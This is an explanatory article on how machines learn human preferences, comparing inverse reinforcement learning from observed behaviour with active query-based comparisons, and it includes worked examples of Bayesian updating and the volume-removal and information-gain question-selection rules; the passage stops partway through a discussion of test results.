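# Learning what someone wants by asking: query-based reward learning and what it demands of the person asked

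## How a machine can learn what someone wants

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program works out what a person wants from evidence the person provides. The evidence may be an action, such as steering a robot arm by hand, or an answer to a question. Query-based reward learning relies on questions, or queries. The program (the learner) offers the person (the respondent) two or more options, records which one the respondent prefers, and revises its estimate of what the respondent wants. Most queries take the form "do you prefer A or B?"

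Researchers turned to this method because it is hard to write down what a machine should aim for. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot given a rough rule will often satisfy it without making the egg the cook wanted. A person who could never write the rule may still be able to pick the better of two attempts. Offering choices may also help with those who cannot explain what they want at all. Parents, doctors and animal keepers use choices this way, but the child, patient or animal may not understand the question.

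### Rewards, trajectories and features

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour by how much someone wants them. In robotics, the rule usually scores a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions such as one path of a robot arm from the counter to the table. The learner tries to recover the respondent's reward function.

Such a rule could have almost any shape, so researchers often narrow the search. They describe each trajectory by a handful of measurements, called features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

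R(trajectory) = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + …

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, worked with a simulated arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Four features matter: the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. The robot has these measurements from the start, so to learn what the respondent wants, it only has to estimate a weight for each feature. A positive weight on distance to the person means the respondent wants the robot to stay far away, a negative weight means they want it close, and a weight of zero means they don't care. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, all of which should end up with a weight of zero.

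A weighted sum simplifies the reward by making every extra metre of distance worth the same as the last one, which often doesn't match what people want. Participants in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) described how far a robot should keep various utensils from a person. Several tied the distance to sharpness, and one wanted the knife further away than the fork but stopped caring beyond a certain distance. A designer can accommodate such wishes with better features, for instance a distance that stops counting after one metre, but somebody has to think of them first. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that a robot should use known features where they fit but should not be tied to them when a person's pushes and pulls match none of them. Christiano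 and colleagues did without hand-written features and used neural networks to compute the reward from the raw observations. That removes the restriction, but nobody can read the resulting reward function as a list of weights.

### Demonstrations and queries

A demonstration is behaviour that a person produces from scratch and the learner treats as evidence of the reward function. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) mentions three ways to give a robot a demonstration: guiding its arm by hand, steering it remotely, or acting in virtual reality. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The learner passively receives whatever the person chooses to show, and the same behaviour may fit several reward functions.

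With a query, the learner composes the options and the respondent only has to pick one, which doesn't require the skill to perform either. In *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues give this as a reason for asking, because people find it difficult to demonstrate the motion of an arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, or even to say how much numerical reward such a motion deserves. If the learner also uses earlier answers to choose its next query, the procedure is an example of active learning. Queries also combine well with demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues use a few demonstrations to form a rough first belief about the reward and then refine it with queries.

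Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT's success, is mainly a query method. People compare pairs of outputs, and engineers fit a reward function to the comparisons, then train a model to score well on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to earlier work on learning from pairwise preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now just one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text.

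### From an answer to a belief

People sometimes pick the option they like less, through haste or because the two are close. The learner therefore needs a choice model, which is an assumed probability of each answer given the respondent's reward function. The usual one for two options goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

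Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options for this respondent, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the rewards are equal, the respondent picks A half the time. A gap of 1 in favour of A raises the probability to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 5 to more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons alone cannot show whether a respondent likes both options or dislikes both.

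The two-option formula above is a special case of the Boltzmann model, which handles any number of options. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person's choices follow their rewards. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. The two-option formula sets β to 1. Because β and the reward gap appear only as a product, researchers cannot tell from answers to a single comparison whether a respondent is careless with strong wishes or careful with mild ones, so they have to fix the scale by convention. Bıyık and colleagues, for instance, cap the overall size of the weights at 1.

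Bayes' rule turns an answer into a new belief. For each reward function it is considering, the learner multiplies its old belief by the probability of the answer under that reward function, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new belief in R ∝ old belief in R × P(answer, if R is true)

Suppose a robot brings someone coffee but has no information about whether they want it to keep its distance or come close. Merker and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which a user teaches a robot to carry a mug but pays little attention to how near it gets to the human. The robot then asks about two trajectories that differ only in that distance. To keep the arithmetic short, the only feature here is the average distance to the person in metres, with a weight of either +1 (keep away) or −1 (come close). The robot initially assigns each weight a probability of 50%.

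It shows two paths. Path A stays 2.5 metres from the person on average and path B stays 0.5 metres away. If the person wants distance, A beats B by 2, and the formula gives an 88% chance that they pick A. If they want the robot close, A trails by 2 and the chance is 12%. The person picks A. Bayes' rule gives

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

so the belief that this person wants distance moves from 50% to 88%.

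In a second case, path A runs at 1.1 metres and path B at 0.9, a gap of only 0.2 metres. The person would pick A 55% of the time if they wanted distance and 45% of the time if they wanted the robot close. They pick A again, and the belief that they want distance rises from 50% to 55%. The same answer shifts the belief much less than in the first case because someone with the opposite wish would have given it nearly as often.

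In this example, each choice of the further path multiplies the odds in favour of "keep away" by exp(gap), which is about 7.4 for a gap of 2 and 1.2 for a gap of 0.2. Ten agreeing answers to the narrow question therefore shift the odds as much as one answer to the wide question. If the person picks A and then, shown the same pair again, picks B, the two answers cancel and the robot is back at 50:50. Bıyık and colleagues describe a self-driving car that asks a question with too narrow a gap. The car estimates that its passenger wants to merge at some speed between 20 and 30 miles per hour, and it asks whether 24.9 or 25.1 would be better. The answer would split the range in half, but the passenger can hardly tell the options apart.

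The result also depends on what the researcher assumes about human error. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the respondent answers at random, because people slip even when one option is far better. With this assumption, the answer to the wide question moves the robot's belief to 84% instead of 88%, and no single answer could take it from 50% to above 95%, however large the gap between the options.

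### Reward-rational choice

The same calculation can use much more than answers to questions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, made approximately in line with the person's reward function. To use a new kind of evidence, a researcher has to specify which options the person was choosing from and which trajectory each option corresponds to. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of the person's choice under each candidate reward function, and Bayes' rule uses those probabilities to update the machine's estimate of what the person wants.

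In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on the screen, and each stands for itself. In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have performed, so the one they performed counts as preferred to all the others. When someone corrects a moving arm by pushing it aside, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and each push stands for the original path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point. An off switch also gives the person two options. Pressing it stands for a trajectory that halts on the spot and stays there, and leaving it alone stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete, so a person who presses it has chosen the first over the second.

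This approach is still in use. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, represent demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections as preferences between trajectories. If the person is perfectly reliable and the reward is a weighted sum, each preference becomes an inequality requiring the true weights to score the chosen trajectory at least as high as the rejected one. Jeon and colleagues describe a comparison as a flat cut through the space of possible weights that rules out everything on one side. A demonstration makes many such cuts at once. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also uses information about when a person intervenes. It compares the corrected movement with the one it replaced, and compares the robot's own movements leading up to the intervention with one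 another.

Although comparisons and demonstrations can be treated alike, the learner knows the options in a comparison and has to guess them in a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead to a worse estimate of the reward. Suppose someone steers the coffee robot past a seated person at half a metre, and a closed door rules out a wide detour. If the learner counts the detour as an option, it will conclude that the person likes the robot close. A query avoids this problem because the learner draws up the list of options itself, but the person asked must be able to make sense of that list.

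### What the formula requires of the respondent

Anyone who feeds answers into the two-option formula and Bayes' rule is relying on three things about the person who gave them.

The respondent must understand the options as the learner does. The learner calculates R(A) from its own description of path A. If the respondent misreads the picture, or watches the cup when the two paths differ in distance, the learner will apply their answer to a different pair of options from the one they had in mind. Merker and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model typically assumes people answer purely by which trajectory has the higher reward, and doesn't account for what they attend to. The respondent also has to understand that the question is about what they want, because if they simply name the option they heard last, their answer will look exactly like a preference.

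Bayes' rule combines answers by multiplying their probabilities, and the learner can do this only if the same fixed reward function R produced all of them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes the standard model as treating answers as noisy but direct measurements of a single hidden reward. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) notes that most models of the respondent are static, meaning that they do not change over the course of the interaction. The formula allows for occasional inconsistency. A person who wants distance but picks the near path one time in eight is behaving as it predicts for a gap of 2. It does not allow for a wish that changes from one day to another, that the person forms while answering, or that shifts because somebody asked. With such a respondent, the learner may grow steadily more confident even though the person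 has no settled wish for it to learn.

The respondent must be able to judge options they have not experienced. The formula includes R(A) whether or not A has ever happened to anyone, and many queries are about hypothetical options. Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated movements because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm is unsafe. Christiano and colleagues' contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and typically answered within three to five seconds. Someone who has never had a robot carry a knife past them at half a metre has to imagine it, and the learner treats their answer as a report of what they would want if it were really happening.

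## The case for watching: learning from behaviour without questions

When a learner only observes a person, that person doesn't have to understand a question or imagine an unfamiliar option. They make real choices and live with the results. They don't have to speak or even know that anyone is recording them, so the method also extends to infants and animals. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, argue that observing decisions "in the wild" could show preferences more accurately than queries, because people may find it hard to judge a comparison in the abstract.

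Behaviour is also plentiful. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of IRL. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the routes it recommended were 16–24% better on the researchers' measure of quality. Economists have used closely related methods for decades. In Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, one team used drivers' car purchases and trades to infer what they want, then calculated how the same drivers would respond to lower taxes that they had never faced. A record of past purchases alone could not have supported that prediction, because the tax had hardly varied.

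### From actions to a reward function

IRL starts from a record of where the person was and what they did there. The learner also needs a model of what each action leads to. For every candidate reward function, it calculates how good each available action would be for someone who had it:

value of an action = reward now + expected value of what follows

The second term takes most of the computation. It depends on the person's later choices, so the learner has to solve the whole planning problem again for each candidate. The learner then replaces the rewards in the Boltzmann model with these values and updates its belief with Bayes' rule, as it would after the person answers a question.

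Suppose a cyclist rides to work and comes to a junction. The left turn leads to a 2-kilometre road over a hill, and the right turn to a flat road of 3 kilometres. One candidate reward function charges 1 for each kilometre and nothing for the hill. Under this candidate, going left is worth −2 and going right −3, so the cyclist should turn right only 27% of the time. The other candidate charges 1 per kilometre and 3 for the hill. Going left is now worth −5, and the chance of a right turn is 88%. If the learner starts at 50:50 and sees one right turn, it moves to

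0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77

so it is 77% confident that the cyclist dislikes the hill. After three mornings of right turns it is 97% confident.

With many features, the learner cannot list every candidate set of weights. A popular alternative, maximum entropy IRL, starts with a guess at the weights, predicts how someone with those weights would behave, and compares the predicted feature totals with the observed ones. If the predicted cyclist climbs more hills than the real one, the method penalizes hills more heavily and tries again, until the totals match. This produces one best-fitting set of weights instead of a probability for each candidate. An early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing.

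### What behaviour can reveal

Some decisions reveal much more than others. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a government deciding whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, no government would order a quarantine, so the decision reveals nothing about how the government weighs public health against freedom of movement. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, governments with different priorities will decide differently.

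They work this out for an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c, and not treating has an expected loss of q × (1 − c). Treating is better when q is above c, so an observer can find c from the probability at which the doctor's decisions switch. A doctor who treats only at 20% and above has a c of 0.2, which means they regard a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

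The observer needs about twice as many decisions to halve the error in this estimate, and only patients near the threshold help to locate it. Laidlaw and Russell also show that the method can work for some doctors who decide imperfectly, such as those who ignore part of the patient's record. But in all these cases the observer must know how likely a heart attack was, given what the doctor saw. A doctor who overestimates the risk would look like one who is especially afraid of missing a case.

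A learner may not need to see any actions. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A robot that enters a room and finds a vase standing in a busy walkway can infer that the owner wants it intact, because an owner who didn't care would probably have knocked it over by now. A basket of apples beside a tree suggests that somebody wants apples, because someone must have picked them. Dust on the vase is weaker evidence, since dust settles whatever the owner wants.

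Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, formalises this reasoning. For a given reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways the owner could have acted that would have left the room as the robot found it. It then adjusts the reward function to maximise that total. Shah and Krasheninnikov tested it in small grid worlds where the robot knew exactly what every action would do, which no household robot does. The method also learns little about a vase in a far corner, because the owner would rarely have walked there and the vase would probably have survived whether or not the owner cared about it. And a messy room gives the robot no reason to think that the owner would like it clean.

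So far the observed person has known what they like and how to get it. Someone still finding out will behave differently from one week to the next. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found in simulations that this can make the person's preferences easier to infer. In their simplest example, a person chooses between two actions. One normally produces an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are swapped. If swaps happen half the time, the choice makes no difference, and someone who knows this reveals nothing by choosing. But if a newcomer who doesn't know this gets an apple and repeats the action, they probably like apples, and if they switch, they probably wanted a banana.

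The advantage depends on how noisy the choices are. In a larger grid world, simulated people who were still learning revealed more about their rewards than experienced ones when choices followed rewards only loosely (β = 2), but less when choices followed them closely (β = 10). The system inferring the rewards also has to account for the person's learning. With 25 possible reward functions, a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. When the system wrongly assumed that the person's behaviour was stable, it barely improved on 4% even after 181 demonstrations. It did much better when it allowed for learning, even with a somewhat inaccurate model of how the person learned. The simulated people were all standard reinforcement learning programs, and humans may learn in other ways.

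Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, set out to prove what an observer can learn in such cases. They first assume only that the person improves, meaning that their average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which choice is best by guessing that the person most wants whatever they chose last, but in general cannot learn anything else. If someone orders the same dish at every visit, they may hate everything else on the menu or like all of it equally, and the observer cannot tell which, however many visits they watch.

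The outlook is better if the person keeps making mistakes of a regular kind. Suppose their estimates of what they like converge on the truth, but they continue to choose according to the Boltzmann model, taking worse options now and then. The observer can then read the rewards from the frequencies, because the gap between two options is

R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) × log(how often A / how often B)

If someone ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, then with β = 1 the inferred reward for thrillers is 0.7 higher than for comedies, and the reward for comedies is 1.1 higher than for documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks over time if the person learns fast enough and has tried every option, and the observer knows β. They conjecture, but have not proved, similar guarantees for predicting how often the person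 will choose each option. They also note that real people don't fit the model well, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate every reward correctly.

### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

A cyclist who turns right every morning may dislike hills, may like the bakery on the flat road, or may simply enjoy turning right. All three explanations fit every ride so far, but they predict different things about what the cyclist would do if the bakery closed.

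Part of this ambiguity is mathematical and would remain even if the learner knew the cyclist's habits perfectly. Give every place on the map an arbitrary bonus h, which the cyclist receives on arriving and pays back on leaving:

new reward for a move = old reward + h(place reached) − h(place left)

Over a ride from home to work, the bonuses in between cancel, so every route gains the same amount, h(work) − h(home), and the best route stays the best. The learner therefore cannot tell from behaviour which h is right. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this is essentially the only ambiguity if the learner knows how the world works, how the person discounts the future and how noisily they choose.

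The learner typically stores its rewards by place and action, so the bonus it has attached to "turn right at the junction" reflects where that turn led when the learner was watching. This does no harm as long as nothing changes, but if roadworks divert the flat road over the hill, the bonus will still be there. Rawat and Rust show that reward functions which agree perfectly in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. They also describe a reward function that scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. It reproduces the behaviour exactly but doesn't explain it, and anyone can write it down without learning anything about what the person wants.

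Researchers can remove the ambiguity if they know the reward of one action in every state. A study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Researchers can instead watch the same person in two environments that work differently enough, which determines the reward function up to a constant.

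Both remedies assume the person has accurate beliefs and chooses sensibly given them. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, points out that a learned reward may reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If the cyclist avoids the hill road because they wrongly think it is closed, the learner will infer that they dislike hills.

### Separating wants from mistakes

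Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens when the learner doesn't know how rational the person is. It then has to infer both a reward function and a planner, their term for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including all their biases. Suppose someone always takes tea over coffee. Here are two explanations:

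Suppose one person gives tea a score of R(tea) = 1 and coffee a score of R(coffee) = 0, and picks the option with the highest score. They take tea. A second person reverses the signs, so that −R(tea) = −1 and −R(coffee) = 0, and picks the option with the lowest score. They also take tea.

Someone who chooses tea over coffee might prefer tea and take the drink they like most, or prefer coffee and always take the drink they like least. A robot that accepted the second explanation would bring them coffee. More observation won't settle which explanation is right, because reversing both the reward and the planner (the process that turns the reward into choices) leaves behaviour the same in every possible situation. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour if the learner may choose the planner freely.

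Armstrong and Mindermann show that the second explanation is barely more complicated than the first, if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, because turning the first into the second takes only a couple of minus signs. Other bad explanations are among the shortest of all, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They acknowledge that they argue for this last claim but do not prove it. Even without it, the tea drinker example shows that simplicity alone cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

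People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible choice, and that a learner needs such "normative assumptions" too. IRL is therefore still usable despite their result, but its conclusions are only as good as the assumptions someone builds into it.

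*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows one way to model people's systematic mistakes. It starts with a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day. A model that treats mistakes as random noise will predict this person's behaviour well but infer that they value smoking. Evans and colleagues instead allow for the possibility that a person holds false beliefs or is inconsistent over time.

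Evans and colleagues model inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, a person who discounts this way compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, they compare 3.23 with 3.44 and prefer to wait. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Not everyone foresees this about themselves. Evans and colleagues imagine someone who walks to a vegetarian café by a route that passes a donut shop, and gives in to temptation when they reach the shop. Someone with the same tastes who foresees the temptation takes a longer route to avoid it.

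The learner uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations of these possibilities and the person's tastes fit the observed walks. One test used three walks, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café by the long route. A standard model inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the third walk as noise. The new model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, because a detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation.

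Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 human judges, and a narrow majority (54%) also thought the person preferred the café. In a separate experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate information rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of a walk. Another 71 people explained a walk in their own words without knowing this, and they more often mentioned a false belief or a plain preference, such as "He did not know there was a closer location." The model ranked the same three explanations highest. These results suggest that the model reasons somewhat like human judges, but they cannot establish whether the judges were right, because the walkers were drawings on a grid and had no actual wishes.

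### Options the person never considered

A person can also fail to notice an option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't see the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

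Freedman and colleagues simulated many such errors. Most were too small to change what the robot did. The harm cancels out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few. The worst errors occurred when the person and the robot each considered options that the other didn't, and only the robot considered the best one. In extreme cases the robot took the person's choice to be the worst available and learned the opposite of what they wanted. In a more realistic test, the simulated person had to cross a grid containing lava and only considered paths that ended at the square labelled "goal". The best of those paths was long and touched the lava. The robot assumed the person could also have stayed away from both the lava and the goal, so it drew badly wrong conclusions about how much they minded lava.

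### Borrowing assumptions from language models

Researchers cannot write down every bias and oversight. Language models may make this unnecessary, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which explains why people do things. A chess champion who makes a weak move in a prize match has probably blundered, while a parent who makes the same move against a young child may be trying to lose. The moves alone don't distinguish these cases, but a reader of ordinary prose can tell them apart, and so can a language model. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the extra assumptions come from the writing, not the behaviour.

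*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines the two approaches. A language model generates hypotheses about what a person might prefer and estimates which actions would be likely under each one. The system then infers the person's preferences from the observed actions, as in IRL. In a first study, it produced sensible hypotheses and drew suitable conclusions from them. The tasks, in which people chose between restaurants, some of which might be closed, were about as simple as the donut example.

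The borrowed assumptions may also be systematically wrong. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares models before and after the training that makes them helpful and well behaved. In games played over several rounds, the models without this training were better at predicting what people did, by a ratio of almost ten to one. The paper attributes this to the extra training teaching models to predict the behaviour people endorse rather than the behaviour they exhibit. A learner that relied on a model trained this way could misread spite or habit, because it would expect too little of either.

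### What watching demands of the person

A person being watched has to be competent, but they don't have to understand anything about the learner. Their actions must follow from what they want closely enough for the learner to infer it. Someone who steers a robot arm clumsily will appear to want a clumsy path. Armstrong and Mindermann note that systematic errors limit IRL on any task that people don't find trivial. Giles and Chan's results support the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them, which helps them get used to an unfamiliar robot but doesn't correct lifelong habits.

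Learning by watching also depends on the right situations arising. A doctor who sees only clear cases never reveals how they weigh a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, and a cyclist whose town has only one road never reveals how they feel about hills. The learner can wait, but some situations are rare, and everyone hopes to avoid others. To learn how close to someone's face a robot may carry a knife, it would have to wait for a person to carry one past somebody else.

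## The case for asking: comparisons chosen by the learner

A learner that asks questions can choose which situations to ask about instead of waiting for them to arise. For example, it can show someone two clips of a robot arm carrying a knife, one passing half a metre from a seated person and the other at two metres, and ask which they prefer. Because the clips are simulated, nobody has to go near a real knife. *CRED* (2026) describes a learner that designs the surroundings as well as the two paths through them. In a study of 25 people, participants found its questions easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding than those of competing methods. But they had been told what to prefer, so the study didn't test how well they could judge their own wishes.

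Questions can also separate explanations that fit the same behaviour. To find out whether the cyclist takes the flat road because of the bakery, the learner can ask which road they would take if the bakery closed. A question also specifies exactly which options the answer refers to. Asking doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because an answer is also behaviour. Someone who always picks what they like least would do the same when questioned. The two-option formula assumes that people tend to pick what they like more.

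Judging a movement takes less skill than producing one, and even skilled people may not demonstrate what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues, which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. A car that learned only from watching its owner would drive more aggressively than the owner wants.

The answer to a comparison between two options carries little information, at most one bit, which is enough to halve a set of equally likely reward functions. Ten perfectly reliable answers could single out one candidate among 1,024 if the questions are well chosen, but might rule out almost nothing if the questions are chosen badly. The case for asking therefore depends heavily on how the learner picks its questions.

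### The questioning loop

Active learning from comparisons repeats a few steps:

1. The learner holds a belief about the reward function.
2. It scores the questions it could ask and picks the one with the highest score.
3. The respondent chooses an option.
4. The learner updates its belief with Bayes' rule.
5. It goes back to step 2, or stops if no question is worth asking.

Ideally, the learner would plan the whole series of questions in advance, including what to ask after every possible answer. No known method can find the best plan in a reasonable time, so the learner usually picks whichever question looks best now, without considering later ones. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) made the search for that question manageable by generating 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and scoring each pair against a sample of reward functions drawn from the learner's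 current belief.

### Volume removal

An early scoring rule, volume removal, gives the highest score to the question that is expected to eliminate the most hypotheses. *APReL* (2021), a paper on a software library for this kind of learning, credits the rule to Sadigh and colleagues. The rule adds up the hypotheses' probabilities after an answer, before Bayes' rule rescales them to total 1, and counts the difference between that sum and 1 as the volume removed.

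The coffee robot from earlier gives "keep away" and "come close" a 50% probability each. Suppose it shows the respondent two paths, and the respondent picks the one further from the person (or either one, if the paths are identical). The table compares three versions of the question.

| Gap between the paths | Left for "keep away" | Left for "come close" | Volume removed | Belief in "keep away" after rescaling |
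|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 88% |
| 0.2 metres | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.50 | 55% |
| None (identical paths) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |

All three questions remove half the volume, although the robot learns nothing from the last one. The rule measures only how much probability the hypotheses lose in total, not which hypotheses lose it.

No other question could score higher than the useless one. For two options, the expected volume removed is

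1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

where P(A) and P(B) are the learner's overall forecasts of the two answers. This reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the learner considers both answers equally likely. If the options are identical, the respondent can only pick at random, so the forecast is 50:50 and the score is as high as possible. Bıyık and colleagues prove this as a theorem for any number of options: a query whose options are all the same is a global optimum of volume removal. They argue that the method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question tends to get stuck on some other, more useful question first.

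Questions are also hard to answer when the options are merely close together. In their example, a household robot reaching for a plate considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Volume removal selects the question "4.9 or 5.1 metres per second?", which is as hard to answer as the self-driving car's question about 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the question with the largest information gain instead:

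information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the reward function)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a question with two possible answers, it is 0 bits if the answer is certain and 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about what the respondent will say. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew what they wanted. This remaining uncertainty arises because the respondent may slip or struggle to tell the options apart, so resolving it tells the learner nothing about what they want.

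For the coffee robot, the first term is 1 bit whether the gap is 2 metres or 0.2 metres, because both answers are equally likely. The second term depends on the gap. With a gap of 2 metres, people pick the path they prefer 88% of the time. An 88:12 split has an entropy of 0.53 bits, so the information gain is about 0.47 bits. With a gap of 0.2 metres, the split is 55:45, its entropy is 0.993 bits, and the gain is only about 0.007 bits. The question with the 2-metre gap therefore gives more than sixty times as much information as the one with the 0.2-metre gap, and a question with identical paths gives none.

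The formula favours easy questions without a separate reward for them, because its second term is small when people would answer confidently whatever they want. The first term prevents the learner from asking only questions with obvious answers. Almost everyone would rather have their coffee in the cup than on the floor, so a question about that would be very easy to answer but would teach the learner almost nothing.

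Information gain also equals the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the reward function. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trace this idea to work on experimental design and data selection by Lindley in 1956 and MacKay in 1992. They also explain that the version based on answers is easier to compute because a comparison has only two possible answers, while the number of possible reward functions may be enormous.

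Researchers can also let people say that two options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues model this by setting a smallest difference in reward that the respondent can perceive. With the value they used, a respondent would answer "about equal" 46% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2, and 22% of the time when they differ by 2. In their simulations, adding this answer consistently reduced mistakes. It also improved volume removal, partly because identical options no longer got the best score, but learning was still faster with information gain.

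Neither rule guarantees the best series of questions. The 2019 paper contains a proof that choosing one question at a time by information gain comes close to the best possible series, but in their later paper, Bıyık and colleagues say that information gain has no such guarantee. A surprising answer can make the next question more valuable than before, contrary to the usual argument that questions become less useful as answers accumulate.

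### When to stop asking

Questions take up people's time, and hard ones can frustrate them. Bıyık and colleagues therefore give each question a penalty, which may depend on how long it takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The learner subtracts this penalty from the information gain and stops asking when the result is negative for every available question.

Suppose the coffee robot can only ask the question with the 2-metre gap, and asks it only when the expected information gain is above 0.1 bits. The expected gain from the first question is 0.47 bits, so the robot asks it. If the respondent picks the further path, the robot becomes 88% confident that they want distance. The expected gain from asking again falls to 0.21 bits, because the robot can partly predict the answer, but this is still enough to ask. If the respondent picks the further path again,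 confidence rises to 98% and the expected gain from a third question is only about 0.04 bits, so the robot stops. If the second answer contradicts the first, the robot is back at 50:50 and the expected gain from the next question returns to 0.47 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, but their proof only compares stopping with asking a fixed number of further questions. A robot that can reconsider after each answer sometimes does better by continuing. If each question carries a penalty of 0.04 bits, a robot following the rule stops after two agreeing answers, because a third question is worth only 0.038 bits. But the third answer has a 13% chance of disagreeing with the first two, which would make a fourth question worth 0.21 bits. That possibility outweighs the expected loss of 0.002 bits on the third question.

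In simulations, the stopping rule still came close to the best possible balance of information and cost. One of the costs was lower for pairs of trajectories that differed mainly in a single feature, because people may find these easier to interpret.

### Testing the two rules

Bıyık and colleagues first compared information gain with volume removal on simulated people, using 100 random reward functions in each of four tasks. The tasks included driving on a road with another car, tossing an object into baskets and reaching past obstacles with a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. Information gain learned faster in all four and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, but random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did. The simulated people also followed the same choice model that the learner used to select its questions, so the test was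 as favourable to the method as possible.

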